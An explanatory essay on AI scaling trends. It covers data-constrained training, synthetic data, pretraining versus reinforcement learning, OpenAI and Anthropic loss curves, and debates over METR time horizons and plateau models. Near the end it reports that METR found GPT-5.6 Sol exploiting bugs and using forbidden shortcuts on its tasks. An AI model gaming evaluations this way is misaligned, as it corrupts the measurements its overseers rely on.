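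Different training methods remove this reversal. The models get worse because they memorize their training text, which is called overfitting. Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens and raised weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Larger models then kept improving, though with diminishing returns, toward a loss of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, which is called ensembling, worked even better. Kim and colleagues estimate that ensembles of ever larger models could match the standard approach with 5.17 times less text. Running many models at once takes a lot of computation, but a single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

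In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast when training on 100 million tokens. An earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations and did worse with more compute. Their recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and went below 3.20 with ten times as much.

So compute can replace text to a useful degree, but these experiments were tiny. Microsoft AI trained its 2026 model on 30 trillion tokens, about 300,000 times as many as Baron and colleagues used. If the need for text doubles every year, a fivefold saving would cover only a little more than two years of growth.

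Developers can also have models write new training text, known as synthetic data. When that text has no source to keep it accurate, repeated training on it can make models lose rare facts and phrasings, which researchers call model collapse. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) therefore trains its text generators to stay faithful to human-written originals.

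Rephrasing existing text seems safe and can bring large benefits. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study of more than 1,000 models, found no harm from rephrased web text, which worked best at about 30% of the mixture. Mixtures that included textbooks generated from scratch showed signs of collapse. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a model reached the same accuracy up to 7.7 times faster on the paper's synthetic data than on a standard web collection, and 2.7 times faster than on a rival synthetic collection.

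Faster training saves compute, but it does not show that rewriting can keep enlarging a fixed stock of text. Patel and Han call this an open question. Microsoft AI used no synthetic text in pretraining, so models of moderate size did not face an absolute shortage of text in 2026.

### Training and inference

Developers can use compute to train a better model or to run a weaker one for longer. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token with it takes about 2N. Generating one token with a 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes as much compute as generating 70 tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model can make 70 attempts with the compute the larger one uses for one attempt of the same length.

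If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs seven attempts for an even chance of solving the problem, while one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 69, and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs 693. Small models can therefore replace large ones on problems they sometimes solve, but the number of attempts they need rises steeply as the problems get harder. More attempts don't help on problems the model never solves. Someone also has to recognize the correct answer among the attempts, which is easy for a program with a test suite and hard for a business plan.

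Average scores can make repeated attempts look more useful than they are. If a model with a 10% average has a one-in-ten chance of solving each problem on every attempt, ten attempts raise its score to about 65%. If it always solves the same tenth of the problems and never the rest, ten attempts add nothing.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes this spread into account when working out how best to divide a budget between training and repeated attempts. The best choice was a much smaller model than the Chinchilla formula recommends, trained on far more text and used many times. The researchers confirmed this by training such models, but all had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the tests were simple.

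Training a smaller model for longer saves compute overall if the model is used enough, even if it answers each question only once. With the 2024 constants, a model half Chinchilla's size needs 2.6 times as much text to reach the same loss, which takes 30% more training compute. It then uses half as much compute for each token it produces, so the savings offset the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Microsoft AI trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter to make them cheaper to run. This substitution requires more text, though, so a developer short of data can't rely on it.

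Longer reasoning differs from repeated attempts because the model can correct itself along the way. Ho and Berg, quoted by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the arrival of reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The estimate covers early reasoning models on mathematics and science tests, so it may not hold for other models or tasks.

Replacing training compute with longer answers raises the cost of every answer. Under the Chinchilla formula, a developer with ten times the training compute would train a model about 3.2 times larger, which would cost 3.2 times as much per token to run. Suppose the smaller model can match it by writing ten times as many tokens. Each answer then costs about three times as much as one from the larger model, but the developer avoids 90% of the training cost. This trade is worthwhile for a few very hard problems but not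 for billions of routine questions. The capacity to make such trades is growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) could sustain AI progress through a slowdown in pretraining only if it works well without further gains in pretraining. Testing this on large language models would be extremely expensive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess instead, because small models can play it reasonably well and a program can check every move.

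The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human chess games. They then trained the models on written-out lines of play, to make them consider several continuations before moving. Finally, they applied RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. They ran RL on models of four sizes with different amounts of pretraining.

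A model's pretraining loss predicted how many puzzles it would solve after RL. The rank correlation, which is 1 or −1 when two orderings match perfectly, was between 0.93 and 0.99 in size, and it was strongest after the most RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute also added a roughly constant amount to a model's success rate, and this amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. Shen and colleagues combine the two findings in one formula:

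success rate = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref)

where T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL.

This suggests that pretraining and RL are complements. The constant-elasticity formula alone doesn't prove it, because in that formula more of one input makes the other more productive unless the two are perfect substitutes. The best way to divide a fixed budget is more informative. With small budgets, starting RL early on a weak model was a mistake because the extra RL did not make up for the missing pretraining. With larger budgets, pretraining brought diminishing returns and the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the models with 20 million parameters.

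RL was also much better at making models reliable than at widening the range of puzzles they could solve. It raised their success rate on the first attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. More pretraining often raised that chance further. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that the model had given less than a 5% chance, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

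Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text. Leading models are far larger. Most of the chess runs also ended before RL began to level off, so the results can't show where RL's limit lies. If the pattern holds for leading models, the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 should also make the company's RL more productive.

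RL has its own data shortage. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that with 6,000 training problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With 500 problems, the gains stopped at 256 attempts, and more attempts worsened results on new problems.

### Which pairs substitute, and how far

| Pair | Relationship | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms | Partial substitutes; the largest gains needed both | Savings of less than 100-fold at small scale, and thousands-fold only in large runs |
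| Model size and data | Complements, with an elasticity of about 0.74 | A model 2.4 times larger makes up for half the data; no model makes up for an eighth |
| Compute and fresh text | Substitutes at first | Repeated text falls to half value after 4 to 10 passes; better recipes saved about fivefold in small tests |
| Training and inference | Substitutes on problems the model can sometimes solve | About tenfold for early reasoning models, at a higher cost per answer |
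| Pretraining and RL | Probably complements | Chess and mathematics models with up to 1 billion parameters |

Most of these substitutions use compute to make up for a shortage of something else. Developers can use it to repeat or rewrite training text, have models reason for longer, or run more RL. Compute itself is much harder to replace. Better algorithms and cleaner data reduce how much is needed, but the largest recorded savings appeared only as training runs grew. A shortage of text would therefore slow AI progress less than a halt in the growth of compute.

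## What happened when gains from pretraining slowed?

Between early 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's pretrained models barely improved at predicting text, but its finished models improved quickly. This period is a rough test of how far reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning can replace better pretraining. It is rough because OpenAI changed several things at once, and nobody knows how capable its models would have become if pretraining had kept improving too. But it involves leading models, whereas most experiments on this question have used tiny ones.

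### The flat years at OpenAI

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase. Public test questions often leak into training data, so a high score may show only that a model has seen the answers. According to Weights & Biases, which makes machine learning tools, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team relied instead on internal data that it kept out of training.

The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives exact losses for several later models and their scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

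| Model | Date | Loss | ECI, Epoch AI | ECI, Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 126 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 129 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 143 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 138 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 147 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | – | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – | – |

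The losses are easier to picture as probabilities. GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 raised this to 40%, and two years later o3 had reached only 41%.

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 18 points higher on Epoch AI's scale and 22 points higher on Anthropic's. Much of that gain came from RL, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. By comparison, GPT-4o was less than 3 points ahead of GPT-4, which was fourteen months older.

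GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, gives some idea of what pretraining could add at the time. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 9 points higher on Epoch AI's scale. Two months later, o3 scored 9 points higher than GPT-4.5, with a loss nearly as high as GPT-4o's.

The same thing happened at Anthropic. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own data, but their scores on its version of the ECI rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

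### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

According to Epoch AI's figures, the best ECI score rose more than twice as fast once reasoning models appeared. But two straight lines will fit past data well if the bend between them is chosen after seeing the data. A better test is whether the bend helps predict scores that weren't used to fit the lines.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this check in April 2026 on four measures of capability. They were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks.

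The mathematics index had to put easy and hard tests on one scale. Epoch AI modeled the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1 and the model's ability is 2 units above the difficulty, the chance is 88%. The computer finds the values of θ, a and b that best match all the recorded answers.

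Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a single straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola (the fastest), which reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to only the early data and used it to predict the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the exercise. This penalizes curves that follow the past closely but predict badly.

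Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up but weak evidence about the exact rate. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites Epoch AI's slope of 16.6 ECI points a year for the frontier, but Epoch AI also gives a figure of 14.

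The study also can't show which change was responsible, because developers began using more RL, using more compute for each answer, and training models to write out their reasoning, all within a few months.

The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI says recent RL has not focused on. If RL and long reasoning caused the speed-up elsewhere, it makes sense that a test with little room for either would not show it. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could also have gone undetected.

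Companies sped up at different times, which strengthens the case that a change in training method caused the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026 that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suspects is because Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later.

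Epoch AI's public scores roughly support this. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. By June 2026 it had reached 162.5, or about 22 points a year. On this account, each company got one lasting increase in speed from a new method and did not keep accelerating. The industry's record combines the two increases.

### How much progress is left at a fixed loss?

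Ivanov tried to measure how fast models would improve if pretraining loss stopped falling. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each pretrained model on text newer than any of them had seen, corrected for differences in how they divide text into tokens, and fitted a formula of this kind:

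ECI = constant + m × loss + k × release date

Here m measures how the score changes with loss, and k is the yearly gain for models with the same loss. The best estimate of k was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about 52% of their progress (interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss.

If this holds for the leading companies, a complete halt in pretraining gains would cut the pace of progress by about half. Progress would continue, but other sources of improvement would not fully replace the lost gains.

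There are reasons to be cautious about the 6.9 figure. It relies on release date as a proxy for everything that improved apart from loss, including the compute used for each answer. Makers of open models may also have trained them to imitate stronger closed ones, and the leaders don't have that source of progress. A company whose pretraining had stalled would also move its researchers and chips to RL, which could raise the figure for a while but exhaust the gains sooner. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold in that situation.

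### The return of pretraining gains

OpenAI's loss began to fall again in 2026. Mowshowitz dates the recovery to GPT-5.3, released in February, the month when METR's fitted line becomes about seven times steeper. The ratio depends on the method, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

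Even the earlier slope is steeper than the decline during the flat years, because it includes the fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Over the next two years, up to o3, loss fell by only about 0.01.

OpenAI says its first groundbreaking results in mathematics came from a model with a loss of about 0.76, overfeed.news reports. The company expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, when a model would give the correct next token a typical probability of about one half. From the unreleased model's 0.732, loss would reach the middle of that range in about three months at METR's faster slope, or nearly two years at the slower one. The timing therefore depends heavily on whether the recent fall is a new trend or a single step.

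Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, 2026. It falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the curve's shape can be compared with another company's, because each company uses its own data and units.

Anthropic's loss curve has a different shape from OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by 0.025 in the seven months to the November model. The later rate is about 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. METR also sees a speed-up in Anthropic's curve, but a less distinct one than in OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

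Even this modest acceleration relies heavily on models Anthropic had not released. Loss fell by only 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model that autumn. An internal model had already matched Fable 5.2's loss to within 0.001 in August. If a curve's early points are dated by release and its last points by internal use, it will steepen at the end even if progress is steady. METR avoided this problem with OpenAI by leaving the company's unreleased model out of its fit.

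Bigger training runs are probably not the main reason for Anthropic's progress. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. Even so, he calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. There are no comparable figures for OpenAI. Raschka would like to see its models' losses plotted against training compute, to show how much of the fall in loss came from using more compute.

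### Why did loss break its trend when capability did not?

The sevenfold acceleration in loss has not yet shown up in capability scores, although it should if lower loss makes models more capable. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index changed trend in early 2026. OpenAI's ECI score rose from 153.3 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, or about 13.5 points a year, much the same rate as in the flat years.

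The simplest explanation for the bend in the loss curve is that it's a measurement artifact, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects. One possibility is that newer models train on more code, so they improve faster on a test made of code than they do in general. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the curve, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

Ivanov's study is somewhat reassuring because its results hardly changed when loss was measured on web pages or mixed text instead of code. But it covers open-weight models and was designed to answer a different question, so it can't rule out a shift toward code at OpenAI. Small technical choices also affect loss. 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article lists several, including how a developer lowers the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) at the end of a run. These choices can worsen the measured loss without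 harming the finished model. Kaplan worries that companies would exploit them to evade a limit, but a company could also change them for innocent reasons and alter the shape of its own loss curve.

A more specific possible explanation is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so if a tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer tokens, each one is harder to predict and the average rises. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.859 on the old scale. Its improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.05, rather than the less than 0.01 shown in the published figures.

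An uncorrected switch could therefore have hidden real progress in 2024 and exaggerated the flat years. It can't explain the steep fall in 2026, which happened later. For a tokenizer alone to lower the loss from 0.902 to 0.761, it would have to split the same code into about 19% more tokens. That is possible in principle, and David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. But nothing suggests that OpenAI made such a change in 2026.

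A delay in applying research could produce the same pattern even if the measurements were accurate. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that all three were built on the same pretrained model or closely related ones. While a company reuses an old pretrained model, it uses its better methods only in small experiments, so their gains appear all at once when it trains a new one. This fits Raschka's description of the period, in which RL got most of the attention while pretraining kept improving in a boring way. Press reports in December 2025 also described OpenAI fixing a troubled pretraining method and starting on a larger model.

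OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If delay is the whole explanation, the decline should return to roughly that pace once the backlog is used up. OpenAI's unreleased model is some evidence that the decline hadn't returned to that pace by November. Its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, a drop that would take more than eight months at 0.04 a year. Whether AI assistance helped speed up this research is a separate dispute.

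Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered another explanation on December 5, 2026, in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. They propose that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens. Two models may be equally good at predicting the next token, but only one may be able to turn ten thousand tokens of reasoning into a solution. The ECI and METR's index both let models write as much as they find useful, so this ability raises scores on both, but pretraining loss does not measure it.

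On this view, OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of tokens, while those in 2026 came more from pretraining. Overall performance could rise at a steady rate even as the sources of the gains changed. Some independent evidence supports treating the two abilities separately. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out any reasoning. If the METR researchers are right, scores on tests that forbid written reasoning should therefore start rising at a different rate in 2026.

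The hypothesis requires gains from token use to have slowed at about the same time that gains from pretraining sped up, a coincidence that needs explaining. This could have happened if researchers moved to whichever method was producing larger gains, or if RL was reaching diminishing returns just as pretraining recovered. The second explanation would weaken the case that RL will prevent a plateau, but a steady ECI is consistent with both.

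It may also be too early to rule out an acceleration in capability. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, its three unreleased models score 175.8 (August 2026), 181.8 (September) and 186.3 (November). That is a gain of 10.5 points in three months, while the public frontier took most of a year to gain as much. But three models are very few, and Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal setup. Fable 5 scores 170 on Anthropic's version and 162 on Epoch AI's.

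Loss and capability need not move together. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would become infinite as soon as a Z appeared. They also point out that Pachocki himself lists the unknown minimum loss as a weakness of the measure. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's code, so the curve can't show how much further pretraining could reduce it.

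### Ord's case against relying on RL

Ord has also made the most detailed argument that RL is a poor replacement for pretraining. In essays published in 2025, he argued that RL uses compute extremely inefficiently, and that much of the apparent gain from reasoning models came from letting them write longer answers.

RL is inefficient because the model learns little per token. In pretraining, it gets feedback on every token, because the real text shows what should have come next. In the usual form of RL, the model writes a long answer and learns only whether the result was right. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome was predictable. When a model succeeds 1% of the time, the average result carries 0.08 bits.

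If each answer is 10,000 tokens long, RL supplies at most one ten-thousandth of a bit per token. A pretraining loss of 0.9 corresponds to about 1.3 bits per token, so by this rough count pretraining supplies roughly 13,000 times as much information per token. The gap widens as models take on longer tasks.

RL could still be scaled up at first with little extra compute because it started from almost nothing. If a company uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL, the first tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 101 to 110 units, or about 9%. The second raises it to 200, and the third to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much. If each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of capability, as it did in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, each equal gain requires ten times as much additional compute as the last. Ord therefore expected the rapid progress of the first reasoning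 models to be hard to repeat.

Longer reasoning raises the cost of every answer. If most of the improvement came from longer reasoning, capability has risen partly because more is spent on each use.

Counting bits of information is the weakest part of this argument, because some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits in pretraining concern spelling, names and phrasing, while a passed test in RL bears directly on what users want the model to do. Whatever RL's efficiency per bit, OpenAI's models rose from 129 to 147 on the ECI in less than a year with almost no change in loss.

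The effects of RL are also hard to separate from those of longer reasoning, because extra tokens help only a model that can use them well, and developers use RL to teach this. If the METR researchers' hypothesis is correct, training improves a model's ability to use extra tokens and doesn't merely raise the cost of running it. Some of the gain that Ord attributes to inference would then come from both RL and longer reasoning.

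RL also need not stay as inefficient as Ord's calculation assumes. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that companies facing a limit on pretraining would evade it by moving ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. This would also give the model feedback on every token again, and the two stages would then differ mostly in name.

Ord's argument about cost is harder to answer. Ivanov's models kept improving at a fixed loss until July 2026, well after Ord wrote, but a straight line fitted over 18 months can't show whether the gains were shrinking by the end. We also don't know how far RL alone could have taken OpenAI, because pretraining recovered within about two years of its first reasoning model. RL and longer reasoning sustained rapid progress through the flat years, but that doesn't show they could do so for a decade.

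### Where answers are hard to check

The evidence that RL made up for slower gains from pretraining comes mostly from mathematics and programming, a limitation Epoch AI warns about in its own study. The three measures that accelerated in that study concentrate on work that a computer can check automatically, which is the work that suits RL best. By contrast, it may take years to learn whether a researcher chose a promising question.

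METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of "AI scaling myths," welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

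Poor scores in one month don't show a trend, and models may be improving quickly at judgment from a low base. But no one has a record of scores on judgment tasks going back to 2023. So for work that a computer can't grade, it is unknown whether RL made up for the flat years in pretraining or whether progress slowed too.

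## Can a series of S-curves keep a trend going?

Several S-curves can add up to one long rise even though each levels off, but the rise lasts only as long as new curves keep appearing. Airspeed rose this way as jets replaced propellers. Similarly, when gains from pretraining slowed at OpenAI, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning kept its models improving.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a 2026 paper by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, models this idea mathematically. It responds to METR's finding that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and argues that a plateau in the near future fits METR's data about as well as continued exponential growth.

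### Multiplying S-curves

Their model splits capability into two parts:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

where h is a model's time horizon and d is its release date. The base ability b comes from everything except training in reasoning, and r is the ability that reasoning adds. Both follow logistic curves from 0 to 1, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each matters. For a model without reasoning, the r term is zero.

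Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because they assume that reasoning is useless without a strong base model and makes a strong one much better. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments give this assumption some support, since reinforcement learning added more to models with more pretraining.

They also prove a theorem for a simpler case, in which any number of identical S-curves with evenly spaced turning points are multiplied together. An S-curve's turning point, or inflection point, is halfway to its ceiling, where it stops getting steeper. The product grows exponentially until the first turning point, more and more slowly until the last one, and then hardly at all.

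This happens because when quantities are multiplied, their proportional growth rates add. Each curve initially adds its full early growth rate to the total, then almost nothing once it has levelled off.

Suppose there are three methods, each of which would double capability every year at first, with turning points in years 10, 20 and 30.

| Year | Curves still rising | Growth of the product |
|---|---|---|
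| 5 | 3 | About 8-fold a year |
| 15 | 2 | 4-fold a year |
| 25 | 1 | 2-fold a year |
| 35 | 0 | About 2% a year |

On a logarithmic scale, this trend slows down by a step at each turning point and is flat after the third. On an ordinary scale, about 94% of the total rise happens between years 25 and 35, so capability seems to rise sharply just as the last method reaches its limit.

To keep up the original pace, a new curve would have to start rising each time an old one levelled off. The theorem rules this out because all the methods in it improve from the first day, so growth on a logarithmic scale can only slow down. Actual growth sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, a rise from 1.7 doublings a year to 2.7. The two-part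 model can produce such a speed-up because reasoning switches on partway through.

### The fits

Ge and colleagues fitted their curves to 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They first tried a single S-curve, whose turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had fitted an S-curve to its earlier data and found a turning point far in the future.

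In the two-part model, the estimated turning point for base ability is 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the one for reasoning is 6 June 2026. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

They offered this as a rival hypothesis and did not call it a forecast. They wrote that continued exponential growth was also plausible, and that they aimed to show how fragile the case for it was. In their conclusion, they argued a little more boldly that growth is plateauing or possibly linear.

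To compare the curves, they calculated the average squared gap between each curve and METR's time horizons:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

These errors are very weak evidence about which shape is right. The two-part model with exponentials turns into a plain exponential as γ₂ shrinks to zero, so if it had been fitted to minimize this error, it would have done at least as well as METR's curve. Its error is instead more than eight times as large, because the curves were fitted to different targets. METR's curve minimizes errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, and the two-part models maximize the probability of the successes and failures on individual tasks. Only the single S-curve minimizes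 the error in the table, which gives it an unfair advantage, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge.

Measuring errors in raw time also makes the fit depend almost entirely on the latest models. With times in minutes, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating GPT-3.5's 36 seconds by a factor of two adds 0.36. So the single S-curve mostly describes a handful of models from 2025, and its good fit is weak evidence that it describes the six years before.

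All the errors are in-sample, meaning they were measured on the same data used to fit the curves. The same is true of METR's exponential, but the two-part model has more parameters to adjust. At most seven of the 15 models had been trained to reason, and the turning point for reasoning falls more than six months after the last of them. Ge and colleagues give an exact date for that turning point, with no margin of error.

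The final plateau comes from the choice of curve. A logistic curve always has a ceiling, so fitting one can estimate where the ceiling is but not whether it exists. Early data also provide very little information about the ceiling, which is the reason METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives for not using logistic fits. For example, of the two turning points that METR and Ge and colleagues found, one is far in the future and the other has already passed.

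Whether growth looks steady depends on the scale used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If so, some of the growth before 2025 was easier to achieve than it looked, and the later growth is more impressive.

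### What METR measured next

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. On 6 June 2025, the best time horizon was between o3's 1 hour 32 minutes and Grok 4's 1 hour 50 minutes, according to METR figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A curve with its inflection point on that date must therefore have had a ceiling of about three to three and a half hours.

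A model had already passed that ceiling when the paper came out. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's 15 models don't include it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours. Eleven days after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end was above the ceiling.

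METR's January 2026 change to its set of tasks doesn't seem to explain much of the jump. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 older models on the new tasks, most of the results fell within the earlier margins of error.

Opus 4.6 was also well above METR's own exponential trend. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, it would have been about four hours in February 2026, a third of what METR measured. Both sides of the argument had predicted too short a time horizon. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40.

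The two-part model takes longer to test because it allowed rapid growth until the middle of 2026. Ge and colleagues don't state a ceiling, but their formula implies one. After reasoning reaches its turning point in June 2026, the reasoning term can at most double, and so can base ability, which is already past its own turning point. The ceiling is therefore less than four times the June 2026 level. If the model matched METR's seven-month trend in June, that level was under seven hours and the ceiling was below about 27 hours.

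Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, well above 27. The models' time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The slowdown that the two-part model projected for the second half of 2026 has not appeared.

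This second result is less certain than the first because long time horizons are hard to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. In June, METR (2026) reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. The model had exploited bugs or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

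The growth rate is more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that stretched every time horizon equally would not make the S-curves more plausible either, because it would raise their ceilings by the same factor. To do that, the error would have to grow with the length of the task. This could happen if the people METR hired for the harder tasks were more skilled, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

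In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that time horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter and grow more slowly than on METR's tasks. This objection concerns what METR's tasks measure, so it doesn't support curves fitted to those tasks.

### Calling the turn too early

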